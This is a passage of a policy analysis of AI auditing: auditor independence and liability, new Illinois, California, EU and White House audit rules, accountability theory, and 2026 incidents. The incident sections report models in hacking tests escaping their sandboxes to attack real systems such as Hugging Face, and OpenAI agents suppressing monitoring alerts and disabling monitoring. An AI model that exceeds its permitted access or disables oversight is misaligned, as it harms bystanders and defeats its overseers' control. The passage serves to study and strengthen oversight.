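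The comparison is rough. The SEC charged Prager Metis with negligence, not deliberate lying, and the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. It also accepted restrictions on taking new clients, which may have cost it more than the fine. An auditor's chance of getting caught at least once also rises with each false report, reaching 81% after 20, so the threat of losing its licence is serious for a habitual liar but much weaker for an auditor that lies once, for its most important client.

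Courts can examine audits that inspectors did not select, and they can order documents and testimony, but they usually act only after someone has suffered harm. Auditors may also try to shift the cost of legal claims to another party through indemnification clauses. The SEC alleged that Prager Metis was not independent because its contracts for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations contained improper clauses of this kind.

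AI auditors are small compared with the developers they examine, and Brundage and colleagues warn that heavy liability may lead auditors to refuse the riskiest systems, where an independent opinion is most valuable. A developer might also sue over an honest report that damaged its sales. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow best practice. They want it drawn narrowly, so that the developer, the auditor or both remain accountable for any harm. For a nonprofit that could never pay $2.5 million, more frequent rechecking is a more realistic deterrent than a bigger fine.

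### What exists for AI auditors

| Check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Back-checks | Proposed, with no established scheme for repeating a sample of audits |
| Planted faults | In use for research, with *AuditBench*'s models free for others to use |
| Public inspection | Proposed, with no equivalent of the PCAOB |
| Accreditation | A new state register in California, and a voluntary standard for disclosing an evaluation's scope, access and limits on publication |
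| Peer review | Possible where evaluators publish, but often without the confidential evidence |
| Rival auditors | Several evaluators at the largest developers, mostly on different questions |
| Liability | General law, with little agreement on what a competent evaluator should find |

Brundage and colleagues propose filling several of these gaps with a single audit standards board for AI, a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards for governments to approve, inspect auditors' work, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire people whom AI companies also want.

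Written standards would give courts and inspectors a basis for judging auditors. *Outsider Oversight* notes that auditors in other industries have struggled with diffuse standards. But standards take years to revise while AI changes within months, so auditors could end up mechanically following outdated checklists. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change, though they recognise that too much flexibility encourages developers to look for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion.

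The board would also need protection from those who oversee it. The PCAOB's recent history shows how quickly a government can replace an inspector's leaders and cut its budget without repealing the law behind it. Brundage and colleagues want the board to have varied funding and many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, with several governments able to appoint and remove members. That would make it harder for one administration to take control. But the US Commerce Department has told its own testing body to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, so the department may not accept an inspector whose board other governments help choose.

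While no such board exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. This needs no new law and could start immediately, but some of the money would come from the companies whose auditors are being assessed.

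## What laws and public commitments require

Few AI developers have to be audited, so an audit standards board would at first oversee mostly voluntary audits. Illinois passed the first American law requiring developers of the most advanced models to hire an outside auditor every year, but the audits do not start until 2028. California will regulate the people who sell AI audits but does not require any company to buy one.

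A developer that wanted to comply as cheaply as possible would look for a lenient auditor. Whether this would work depends mostly on who chooses the auditor and who checks the auditor's work.

| | Who must have an audit | Who may audit | Who selects and pays | Who checks the auditor | Legal effect of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of advanced models, every year from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer | No named body | Meets a legal duty, and may reveal violations |
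| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody | Registered auditors, with independent verification organisations (IVOs) as a voluntary upper tier | Whoever wants the audit | A state agency, mainly after complaints | Relevant but not conclusive if someone sues over harm |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No rules | No rules | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies that signed the code, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | The developer | No named body, but the European Commission can test the model itself | Helps to show compliance with the Act |
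| White House accord | The signatories, by their own promise | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | The company | Nobody outside the company | None |
| California panel's proposals | Large developers of advanced models | Licensed IVOs | Companies pay, and the state might choose | The state, as licensor | Regulators receive the full findings |

### New York, the White House and the European Union

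New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53, California's earlier law on advanced models, requires a yearly outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September promises outside checks. The National Law Review describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its own models, an internal team tests whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator tests it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

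The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no method of testing, and it does not require companies to publish the audit results. A developer could therefore comply by hiring a lenient consultant for a week and passing the report to its directors. The board committee is the most useful of the four layers, because directors who have received a written warning may find it harder to ignore than managers with a launch date to meet, but they can act only on what the auditor tells them. The accord acknowledges that its steps might one day become law, but until then a company that abandons them faces no penalty.

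The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, but it lets them do this themselves. The code of practice that accompanies the Act is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. Companies that sign the code promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their models as well, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Companies that cannot find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Few people can do this work, so developers may use this exception often.

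The developer chooses the evaluator, so a lenient one could satisfy the code. Choosing a lenient evaluator would be riskier than in the United States, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also demand access to the model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to evaluate models is the closest equivalent in current law to the back-checks in Gujarat, but the Commission would be testing the model rather than the evaluator, and it does not have to repeat a random share of evaluations.

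### Illinois requires an audit before there is a profession to do it

Illinois's law passed with very little opposition, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires certain developers to publish a safety framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party every year to check their compliance. These requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

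The auditor must be competent and have experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

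The Act does not license or register auditors, or create a board to discipline them. James and Chase Malackowski observe in The Korea Times that it requires an audit from "a profession that does not exist". They run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain if such a profession were created, but their description of who might do the audits is plausible. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls, but would have to add expertise in advanced models. Evaluators have that expertise, but they mostly test models and do not certify compliance.

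The Malackowskis also say that the Act forbids evaluators with research ties to a developer, but its text forbids only a financial interest. It is unclear whether that term covers the free computing credits that METR has received from several developers, or Accenture's joint investments with Anthropic. Nobody will rule on such cases in advance, so developers and their lawyers will decide first.

They compare AI with electricity in the 1890s, when an insurance investigator in Chicago opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories to test products that were setting buildings on fire. In their account, someone first finds a way to measure a new technology, then a profession forms around the measurement, and then people in the market come to trust it. Illinois has reversed part of this order by requiring the audit first. That could speed up the process, because firms will train auditors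 once they are sure of having customers. But auditors will still be working out how to do the job when they write the first few years of reports.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, which leaves much of the standard to the developer. A framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects its models from theft and manages risks from models it uses internally, but the Act does not specify where any threshold should be. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice significant help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" for such a model. Releasing the model would break the first developer's promise, but the second developer could release almost any model and still get a clean report from a strict and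 honest auditor.

A developer in Illinois may not need a lenient auditor to pass an audit, because it could write a vague framework that is easy to comply with. But it must publish the framework and justify any important change within 30 days, so critics can at least see how vague the framework is.

A developer with a demanding framework has more to fear from an honest audit. It must publish the auditor's report within 30 days and send a redacted copy to the state's attorney general, who can sue a developer for not following its own framework. If the auditor finds that the developer broke its promises, the attorney general therefore receives evidence against it. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so such a company would probably worry more about bad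 publicity than the fine.

None of these penalties falls on the auditor. The attorney general could argue that an incompetent audit did not count as an audit, but the developer would pay the penalty. An auditor that signs a careless report risks mainly its reputation. The Act does help outsiders judge the auditor, because the report must describe the methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

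The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety from the report, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Illinois officials, like other readers, normally receive the redacted version. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so it might still come out in a lawsuit.

Anthropic has proposed a stricter rule for federal law. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill, quotes a framework that the company released in June 2026. Under the framework, an evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report, stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with any of the main claims. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except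 for confidential information. An evaluator could still be lenient, but its review would be public and under its own name.

Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's Act, but only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. The White House accord would not qualify because it imposes no requirements. Congress could still override the Act with a weaker law.

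### California's register and its voluntary upper tier

California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, the first requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

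To register, auditors provide their contact details, any certificates they hold, the laws they audit against, a description of their services in up to 500 words, and their standard operating procedure, from which they may redact trade secrets. They do not have to pass an examination. Their teams must have the skills for each audit, but the agency does not test this before they start work. Being listed on the public register therefore does not certify an auditor's competence.

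To remain independent, registered auditors cannot audit a system they helped to build, or a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They also cannot assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

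Licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This gives them an advantage in winning audit work. It also brings in people who already have a code of conduct and a disciplinary body, which other AI auditors lack.

The auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. That is a good rule, and Illinois has no equally explicit one. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require either to publish it or send it to the state. The agency can investigate after a complaint and remove an auditor from the register, but few people outside the client will have seen the auditor's work. The auditor's employees are the most likely source of complaints, and the law protects them from retaliation.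 Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, which would let someone recheck an old audit.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), adds a voluntary upper tier. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing that it knows how to assess an AI system's risks and choose the measures for doing so. The Assembly committee called IVOs "effectively super-auditors". An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Each year, IVOs must report changes in their methods and funding to the agency and the legislature. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

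METR's study of how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic would probably not count as a covered audit, because it did not examine controls that state law requires. Much of the work that matters most for alignment may therefore fall outside the register. SB 813 allows for such evaluators, since an IVO does not have to do compliance audits.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law's deadline. Mondaq's account of the order gives two different deadlines for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. With either date, auditors could register more than a year before they have to.

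California's regulation of auditors probably does not extend to the audits that Illinois requires. California's register covers audits of compliance with "state law", which presumably means its own, and Illinois does not require its auditors to be on any register. A developer could cite its auditor's registration in California as evidence of competence, but that would prove little, because California will state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

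### What an audit is worth in court

Californian companies do not have to hire an auditor, so they need some other reason to hire one. The first version of SB 813 to deal with AI offered a strong one. A developer sued over harm done by an AI system could have defended itself by showing that an approved private body had certified the system at the time. Legislators weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

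A lenient auditor is worth more to a developer if its certificate defeats legal claims outright than if the audit only counts as evidence. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of facing a $500 million claim, and a 50% chance of losing if it does. Its expected loss is $25 million. A certificate that defeated every claim would be worth the full $25 million, however careless the audit. An audit that only served as evidence, and lowered the chance of losing to 40%, would be worth $5 million.

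A careless audit may be worth even less, because the injured person's lawyers can question the auditor and obtain the working papers. This gives California some protection against lenient auditors without relying on the agency, but only after someone has been hurt, and only if the case gets far enough for anyone to examine the audit.

An honest audit can also count against the company that paid for it. The report must list deficiencies, and a developer that ignored a reported deficiency would look worse in court than one that never knew about it. Some companies will fix the deficiencies, but others may avoid commissioning an audit or limit it to the parts of the business they expect to pass.

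### From regulatory markets to IVOs

The idea behind IVOs comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. In the market they proposed, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way of achieving them. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.

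A private regulator in this design does more than an auditor, because it can write rules, inspect its clients and penalise them. The government checks whether the regulator's clients are meeting the required outcomes, and can withdraw the regulator's licence if they are not. Bova and colleagues proposed vigilant incentives for markets of this kind. These incentives take money back from auditors that miss dangers.

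SB 813 kept the idea of private bodies that a government approves, but dropped most of what was meant to keep them honest.

| Safeguard | Hadfield and Clark | First AI version of SB 813 | SB 813 as passed | Panel's proposals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must use a private regulator or IVO | Yes | No, but a certificate gave a defence in court | No | Yes, for large developers |
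| Government sets the standard for AI systems | Yes, as outcomes | Partly, through minimum requirements for each body's plan | No | Yes, as baseline standards |
| Government approves the private body and can remove it | Yes | Yes, for renewable three-year terms | Yes | Yes |
| The private body can act against a company | Yes, with a range of penalties | Yes, by withdrawing its certificate | No | It reports to the state, which can act |
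| The private body answers for its clients' results | Yes | Partly, through an annual report on remaining risks | No | Not clearly |

The loss of a government standard may matter most. As late as June 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Fathom sponsored the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The final law dropped the commission and both standards. Instead, the agency identifies existing standards to use in choosing IVOs, and each applicant proposes its own tests. Two IVOs could therefore apply very different tests to the same model, and a developer could choose the IVO with the easier tests.

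The last row of the table is the weakest point even in the new proposals. The agency can remove an IVO for misconduct or incompetence, but the law does not list bad results among the reasons the agency must consider. Suppose an IVO passes ten systems and three of them cause serious accidents within a year. If its paperwork is in order and it has no conflicts of interest, the agency would have to argue that the accidents cast doubt on the IVO's competence. Under the original design, a bad record alone would be grounds for removal.

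That original test would be hard to apply to the worst risks from AI. A government can count car crashes and compare one regulator's clients with another's, but it shouldn't wait for AI catastrophes to judge IVOs, and years without one might reflect luck. The agency could instead compare IVOs on smaller incidents, or plant faults and see which IVOs find them.

### What California's panel wants to change

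Newsom's order also asked a group of experts to recommend stronger laws. The group had four members, including Hadfield, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report in November 2026.

The report proposes restoring several safeguards that SB 813 lost. The state would set baseline standards, and large developers would have to have their models tested independently throughout training, development and use. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators could then see information that a developer keeps secret from its competitors.

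The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. This proposal would do more than any other to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, but it is also among the most tentative.

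Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. A percentage surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one. At 10%, it would add $300,000 to a $3 million audit and $50,000 to a $500,000 one. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise the same money without this effect. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering its Act, and a state could use a similar levy to pay auditors.

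Developers would have 48 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the current 15 days. Faster reporting would help the state check auditors as well as developers, because an incident soon after a clean report is a good reason to re-examine the audit. The state could order a developer to shut down a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The evidence might come from an IVO's unredacted findings, so the risk of a shutdown would give a developer a much stronger reason to want a lenient IVO than a $1 million fine would.

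None of this is law yet. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on the recommendations in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). If legislators make audits compulsory but let developers choose among licensed IVOs, a developer will be able to satisfy the law by hiring a lenient IVO, as long as that IVO keeps its licence.

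## Accountability: who must answer, and what follows

A law can require an audit without settling who must answer if the audited model later causes harm. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing an account of what happened is therefore not enough. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional association or a journalist.

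Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his definition also fits AI companies. The forum can leave punishment to others. An audit office, for example, can expose waste but usually cannot stop it, so it relies on parliament to press the minister. Consequences can also be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

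A published audit can therefore meet the first part of the definition without meeting the last. METR could publish its conclusion that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating, but nobody could require the company to respond, and the publicity may not have hurt it. An audit contributes to accountability when its findings reach someone who can act on them, such as a board that can cancel a launch or an attorney general who can sue.

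### Many hands

So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that outsiders cannot easily tell who was responsible for it. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens adds that people often leave before their ideas have visibly failed, while their successors follow old rules whose origins they may not know. He describes four ways for a forum to respond:

- It can hold the whole organisation responsible as a single body.
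- It can hold the person at the top responsible for everything, as parliaments do with ministers.
- It can hold any member responsible for what the group did.
- It can judge each person on their own contribution.

Bovens considers judging each person individually the fairest approach, but it requires detailed evidence of who did what. Treating the organisation as a single body removes the need for that evidence.

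The people who contribute to a harm involving AI often work for different organisations. Suppose a hospital's AI agent sends patients' records to the wrong address. The developer trained the model, an evaluator reported that it handled private data well, and the hospital allowed the agent to send email. If any of the three had acted differently, the records might have stayed private, so each can truthfully blame the other two. Treating each organisation as a single body does not settle how to divide the blame between them.

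### Tests that reached real systems

Developers and evaluators test a model's hacking ability by telling it to break into a simulated network. In several tests in 2026, models also attacked real systems. The table combines accounts by OpenAI (2026), Anthropic, PBS and ComplexDiscovery. Irregular is a company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers.

| Incident | Who set up the test | Who noticed | Who told whom | Who bore the cost |
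|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face in July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's security team | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which published an account on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude models break into outside systems in four incidents, the first in January | Irregular | Anthropic, from records of old tests | Anthropic contacted Irregular and three affected organisations on 27 July, and published an account on 30 July | The outside organisations |
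| An OpenAI model attacks a real website | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI published an account on 4 August | The website's owner |
| Models from two developers go beyond a test that began on 25 July | UK AI Security Institute | The institute's own security monitoring, on 28 July | The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI published an account the next day | Outside online services that the models misused |

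No independent body responsible for checking the tester found the fault in any of these cases. This supports Freedman and Hadfield's complaint that no such institution was in a position to find out. Two of the organisations that Claude had broken into told Anthropic they had not noticed.

The order of events suggests that one disclosure can bring other problems to light. Anthropic began reviewing its old tests two days after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack. Two days after Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's model in the same testing environment. The timing makes it likely that Anthropic's warning led Irregular to the second problem, though the accounts do not establish this. If OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, the faults in Irregular's environment might have lasted months longer.

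Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and identified six affected runs across three incidents. Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* that the review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged, and reported the same four incidents and no others as serious. Since Claude was judging the conduct of other Claude models, METR's independent investigation of the four incidents will be a useful second check.

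### Evaluators as a source of risk

To test hacking ability, an evaluator removes some of a very capable model's safeguards and tells it to attack a simulated network. If that network is connected to a real one, the evaluator has created a new danger.

Irregular had connected its environment to the internet by mistake. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In OpenAI's case, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The UK AI Security Institute had enabled internet access deliberately, so that models could download tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. It had named several systems as out of bounds but had not explained how the models could use the internet. Of the 19 events it identified, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved another developer's models.

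The institute had a good reason for its decision. A test without internet access may understate what a model can do, and CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular also considers access necessary for a full test. But the evaluator and the developer benefit from a realistic result, while much of the harm from an accident in a connected test falls on people who never agreed to take part. Evaluators left to decide for themselves will therefore probably connect their tests more often than the public would want.

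Irregular used the same environment to test more than one developer's models, so a single fault exposed several companies. The shortage of evaluators makes such sharing more likely. A law that made testing compulsory without setting rules for containment could also lead inexperienced firms to build their own environments. These risks are a reason to inspect how evaluators contain a model as well as how accurately they report on it. Testing less would be a poor response, since customers and criminals will connect the same models to the internet anyway.

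Irregular published an explanation of what had happened, but critics found little in it they could check. According to The Record, the post had no dates, no names of the people responsible for the repairs, and no criteria outsiders could use to verify the repairs. While its audit was still under way, Irregular said there were no active issues. It promised a paper on good practice but gave no publication date.

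The explanation was not addressed to any particular forum, and the only obvious consequence would have been losing customers. On 4 August, six days after hearing from Irregular, OpenAI wrote that it looked forward to continuing the partnership. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since Irregular had paused the tests and begun repairs. But developers that value an evaluator's skills and share responsibility for the test are unlikely to judge it as strictly as others might.

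### Reasons to report late

A developer controls the model and its safeguards. It can also search records from many tests, as Anthropic did, while an evaluator may see only records from its own tests. But reporting an incident can delay the developer's launch and give regulators evidence for a lawsuit.

Suppose reporting an incident promptly would cost a developer $20 million, while hiding it and being found out would cost $50 million. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 40%. A government can lower that threshold to 10% by raising the cost of concealment to $200 million, or to 20% by halving the cost of a prompt report. Anthropic's decision to report is more creditable because most of the organisations it contacted had noticed nothing, so discovery may have seemed unlikely. But its rival had just published a similar incident, so Anthropic may have expected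 questions.

A developer can also blame the evaluator, who built the environment. Anthropic instead wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. This is a sensible rule when two organisations could each have prevented an accident, because otherwise each may leave the checks to the other. If Anthropic and Irregular had both checked the internet connection before every test, one could have caught the other's mistake.

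An evaluator knows how it built the test, what it told the model and which connections it left open. Reporting a fault in any of these can damage the business it depends on, and a confidentiality agreement may give it a respectable reason to delay the report. The evaluator can also blame the model for exceeding its instructions, or the developer for supplying such a model.

The UK AI Security Institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but took another six days to tell OpenAI. Investigators may need several days to establish what happened, but the owner of a system under attack needs a warning much sooner, even an incomplete one, to prevent further damage. A reporting rule could therefore set deadlines of hours for warning anyone affected, a day or two for telling the developer, and longer for publishing an account.

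### What deployers control

A deployer decides what a model may do inside its own organisation. Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices. The wholesaler knows which suppliers are genuine and how large a normal payment is, but the developer cannot. The wholesaler could let the agent pay only accounts that an employee has approved, and no more than $5,000 at a time. If the agent paid 10 invoices wrongly in a year, the loss would be at most $50,000. If the wholesaler also recorded who approved each limit, it would be easier to establish who was responsible.

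The payment software has to enforce these limits, because a written instruction may be mistaken or the agent may ignore it. In Irregular's tests, for example, the instructions described a restriction that did not exist. Before giving the agent real work, the wholesaler should use the agent's account to attempt a forbidden payment and confirm that the software blocks it.

The wholesaler also needs to test the agent on the kind of work the wholesaler will give it. It could connect the agent to a copy of the payment system, include forged invoices among the test cases, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model or an employee gives the agent a new tool. The developer's tests cannot replace this, because they do not include the wholesaler's software and permissions. A model that passed a careful audit can still do great damage if a deployer gives it unrestricted access to a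 bank account.

When something goes wrong, the deployer's logs are often the best evidence of who was at fault. They should record which version of the model was running, what information it received, what it did and who approved it. The agent must not be able to alter the logs. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

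As with training records, a random sample of logs can easily miss a rare fault. With six affected runs among 141,006, someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. So besides reading logs occasionally, a deployer needs automatic alerts for particular events, such as a payment to a new account.

A deployer that has granted an agent careless permissions has a reason to keep poor logs, because good ones would show that the agent did only what it was allowed to do. Without them, the deployer can blame the developer for a faulty model, while the developer blames the deployer for its permissions. A regulator or insurer could discourage this by assuming that a deployer that cannot produce the logs was at fault.

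Incident reports matter because each deployer sees only a small part of how a model behaves. Suppose a fault affects one task in 10,000, and 100 deployers each give the model 5,000 tasks. About 61 will not see the fault, and most of the others will see it once and may dismiss it as a fluke. If deployers reported every occurrence, the developer would receive about 50 reports and could recognise a pattern.

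When a deployer reports an incident, most of the benefit goes to the developer's other customers, some of whom may be the deployer's competitors. Reporting may also worry the deployer's own customers or require it to admit that its settings contributed. Developers could make reporting a condition of use and offer help with repairs in return. But developers have their own reason to play down what they learn, so a regulator should receive reports of serious incidents directly.

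Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises organisations using AI agents, wrote that two developers' disclosures in nine days established that "the risk is no longer hypothetical", though not that there was an industry pattern. The incidents were tests with safeguards removed, so they are weak evidence about how often an ordinary deployed agent will attack anyone, but they are stronger evidence that an organisation can wrongly believe it has isolated an agent.

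### Internal audit and the power to stop

Directors can find it almost as hard as outsiders to tell what is happening inside a developer, because most of what they hear comes from managers who want their projects to go ahead. Many large companies therefore have an internal audit team, which checks the company's own controls and reports directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how AI developers could set one up. The head of the team proposes an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it.

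Gomez and colleagues describe audits at three levels:

| Level | What the auditor checks | How long the findings last | Question raised by the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities and whether safeguards work | Shortest, because models and methods of attack change quickly | Does the model stop when it realises it may have reached a real system? |
| Systems around the model | Access, logging, monitoring and incident response | Longer | Has anyone confirmed that the testing environment is isolated? |
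| Governance | Who approves, escalates and overrides decisions | Longest | Who can stop a test, and whom must they tell? |

Developers' outside evaluations have focused on models. Failures in the systems around the models contributed at least as much to the 2026 incidents, and those systems are easier to audit. An internal auditor does not need to understand neural networks to ask for proof that someone tested a network's isolation last week.

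Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who warned that internal audit could slow development, that few people have the expertise, and that independence is hard to preserve in founder-led companies. They also cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover roughly three releases at once. More frequent audits would be timelier but would take up more of the safety teams' time.

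The board can hold managers to account because it can dismiss them or change their pay. But directors also want the company to succeed, and they may prefer not to question managers. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose an internal audit team, an outside firm or someone else to do the assessment. Whoever does it, the company is still checking itself, so outsiders should treat the results mainly as help for the directors.

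An internal auditor who could stop a training run would later have to audit that decision, so someone else should have that power. Who that should be depends on how quickly the danger develops. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and many boards need longer than that to arrange a meeting. The UK AI Security Institute contained its incident within about an hour because the people who saw the warning could stop the tests.

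This suggests that any member of the team on duty should be able to stop a test or a training run, but restarting it should require agreement from senior safety staff who do not depend on the project's success. The board should hear about every stop and about every warning that managers overruled. Some stops will be unnecessary and expensive. Employees will use this power only if they trust the company not to punish honest mistakes, and the dismissal of three safety researchers may have weakened that trust at OpenAI.

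Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with state officials when it restructured in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A release can wait for this review, but one held just before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the models attacked it during testing. The committee would also need the power to refuse a release, and the support of directors when a refusal cost the company money.

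### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A court can compel OpenAI to answer questions and order it to change its conduct, which the readers of a published audit cannot do.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it monitored such tests, and of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about.

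The state claims that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim directly addresses the cost to bystanders, since the state argues in its complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from companies' unsafe experiments.

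OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Anthropic's incidents support OpenAI's point that the problem is wider than one company. But that point does not answer the allegation that OpenAI's own monitoring failed to notice an attack by hundreds of its agents in an environment it had built.

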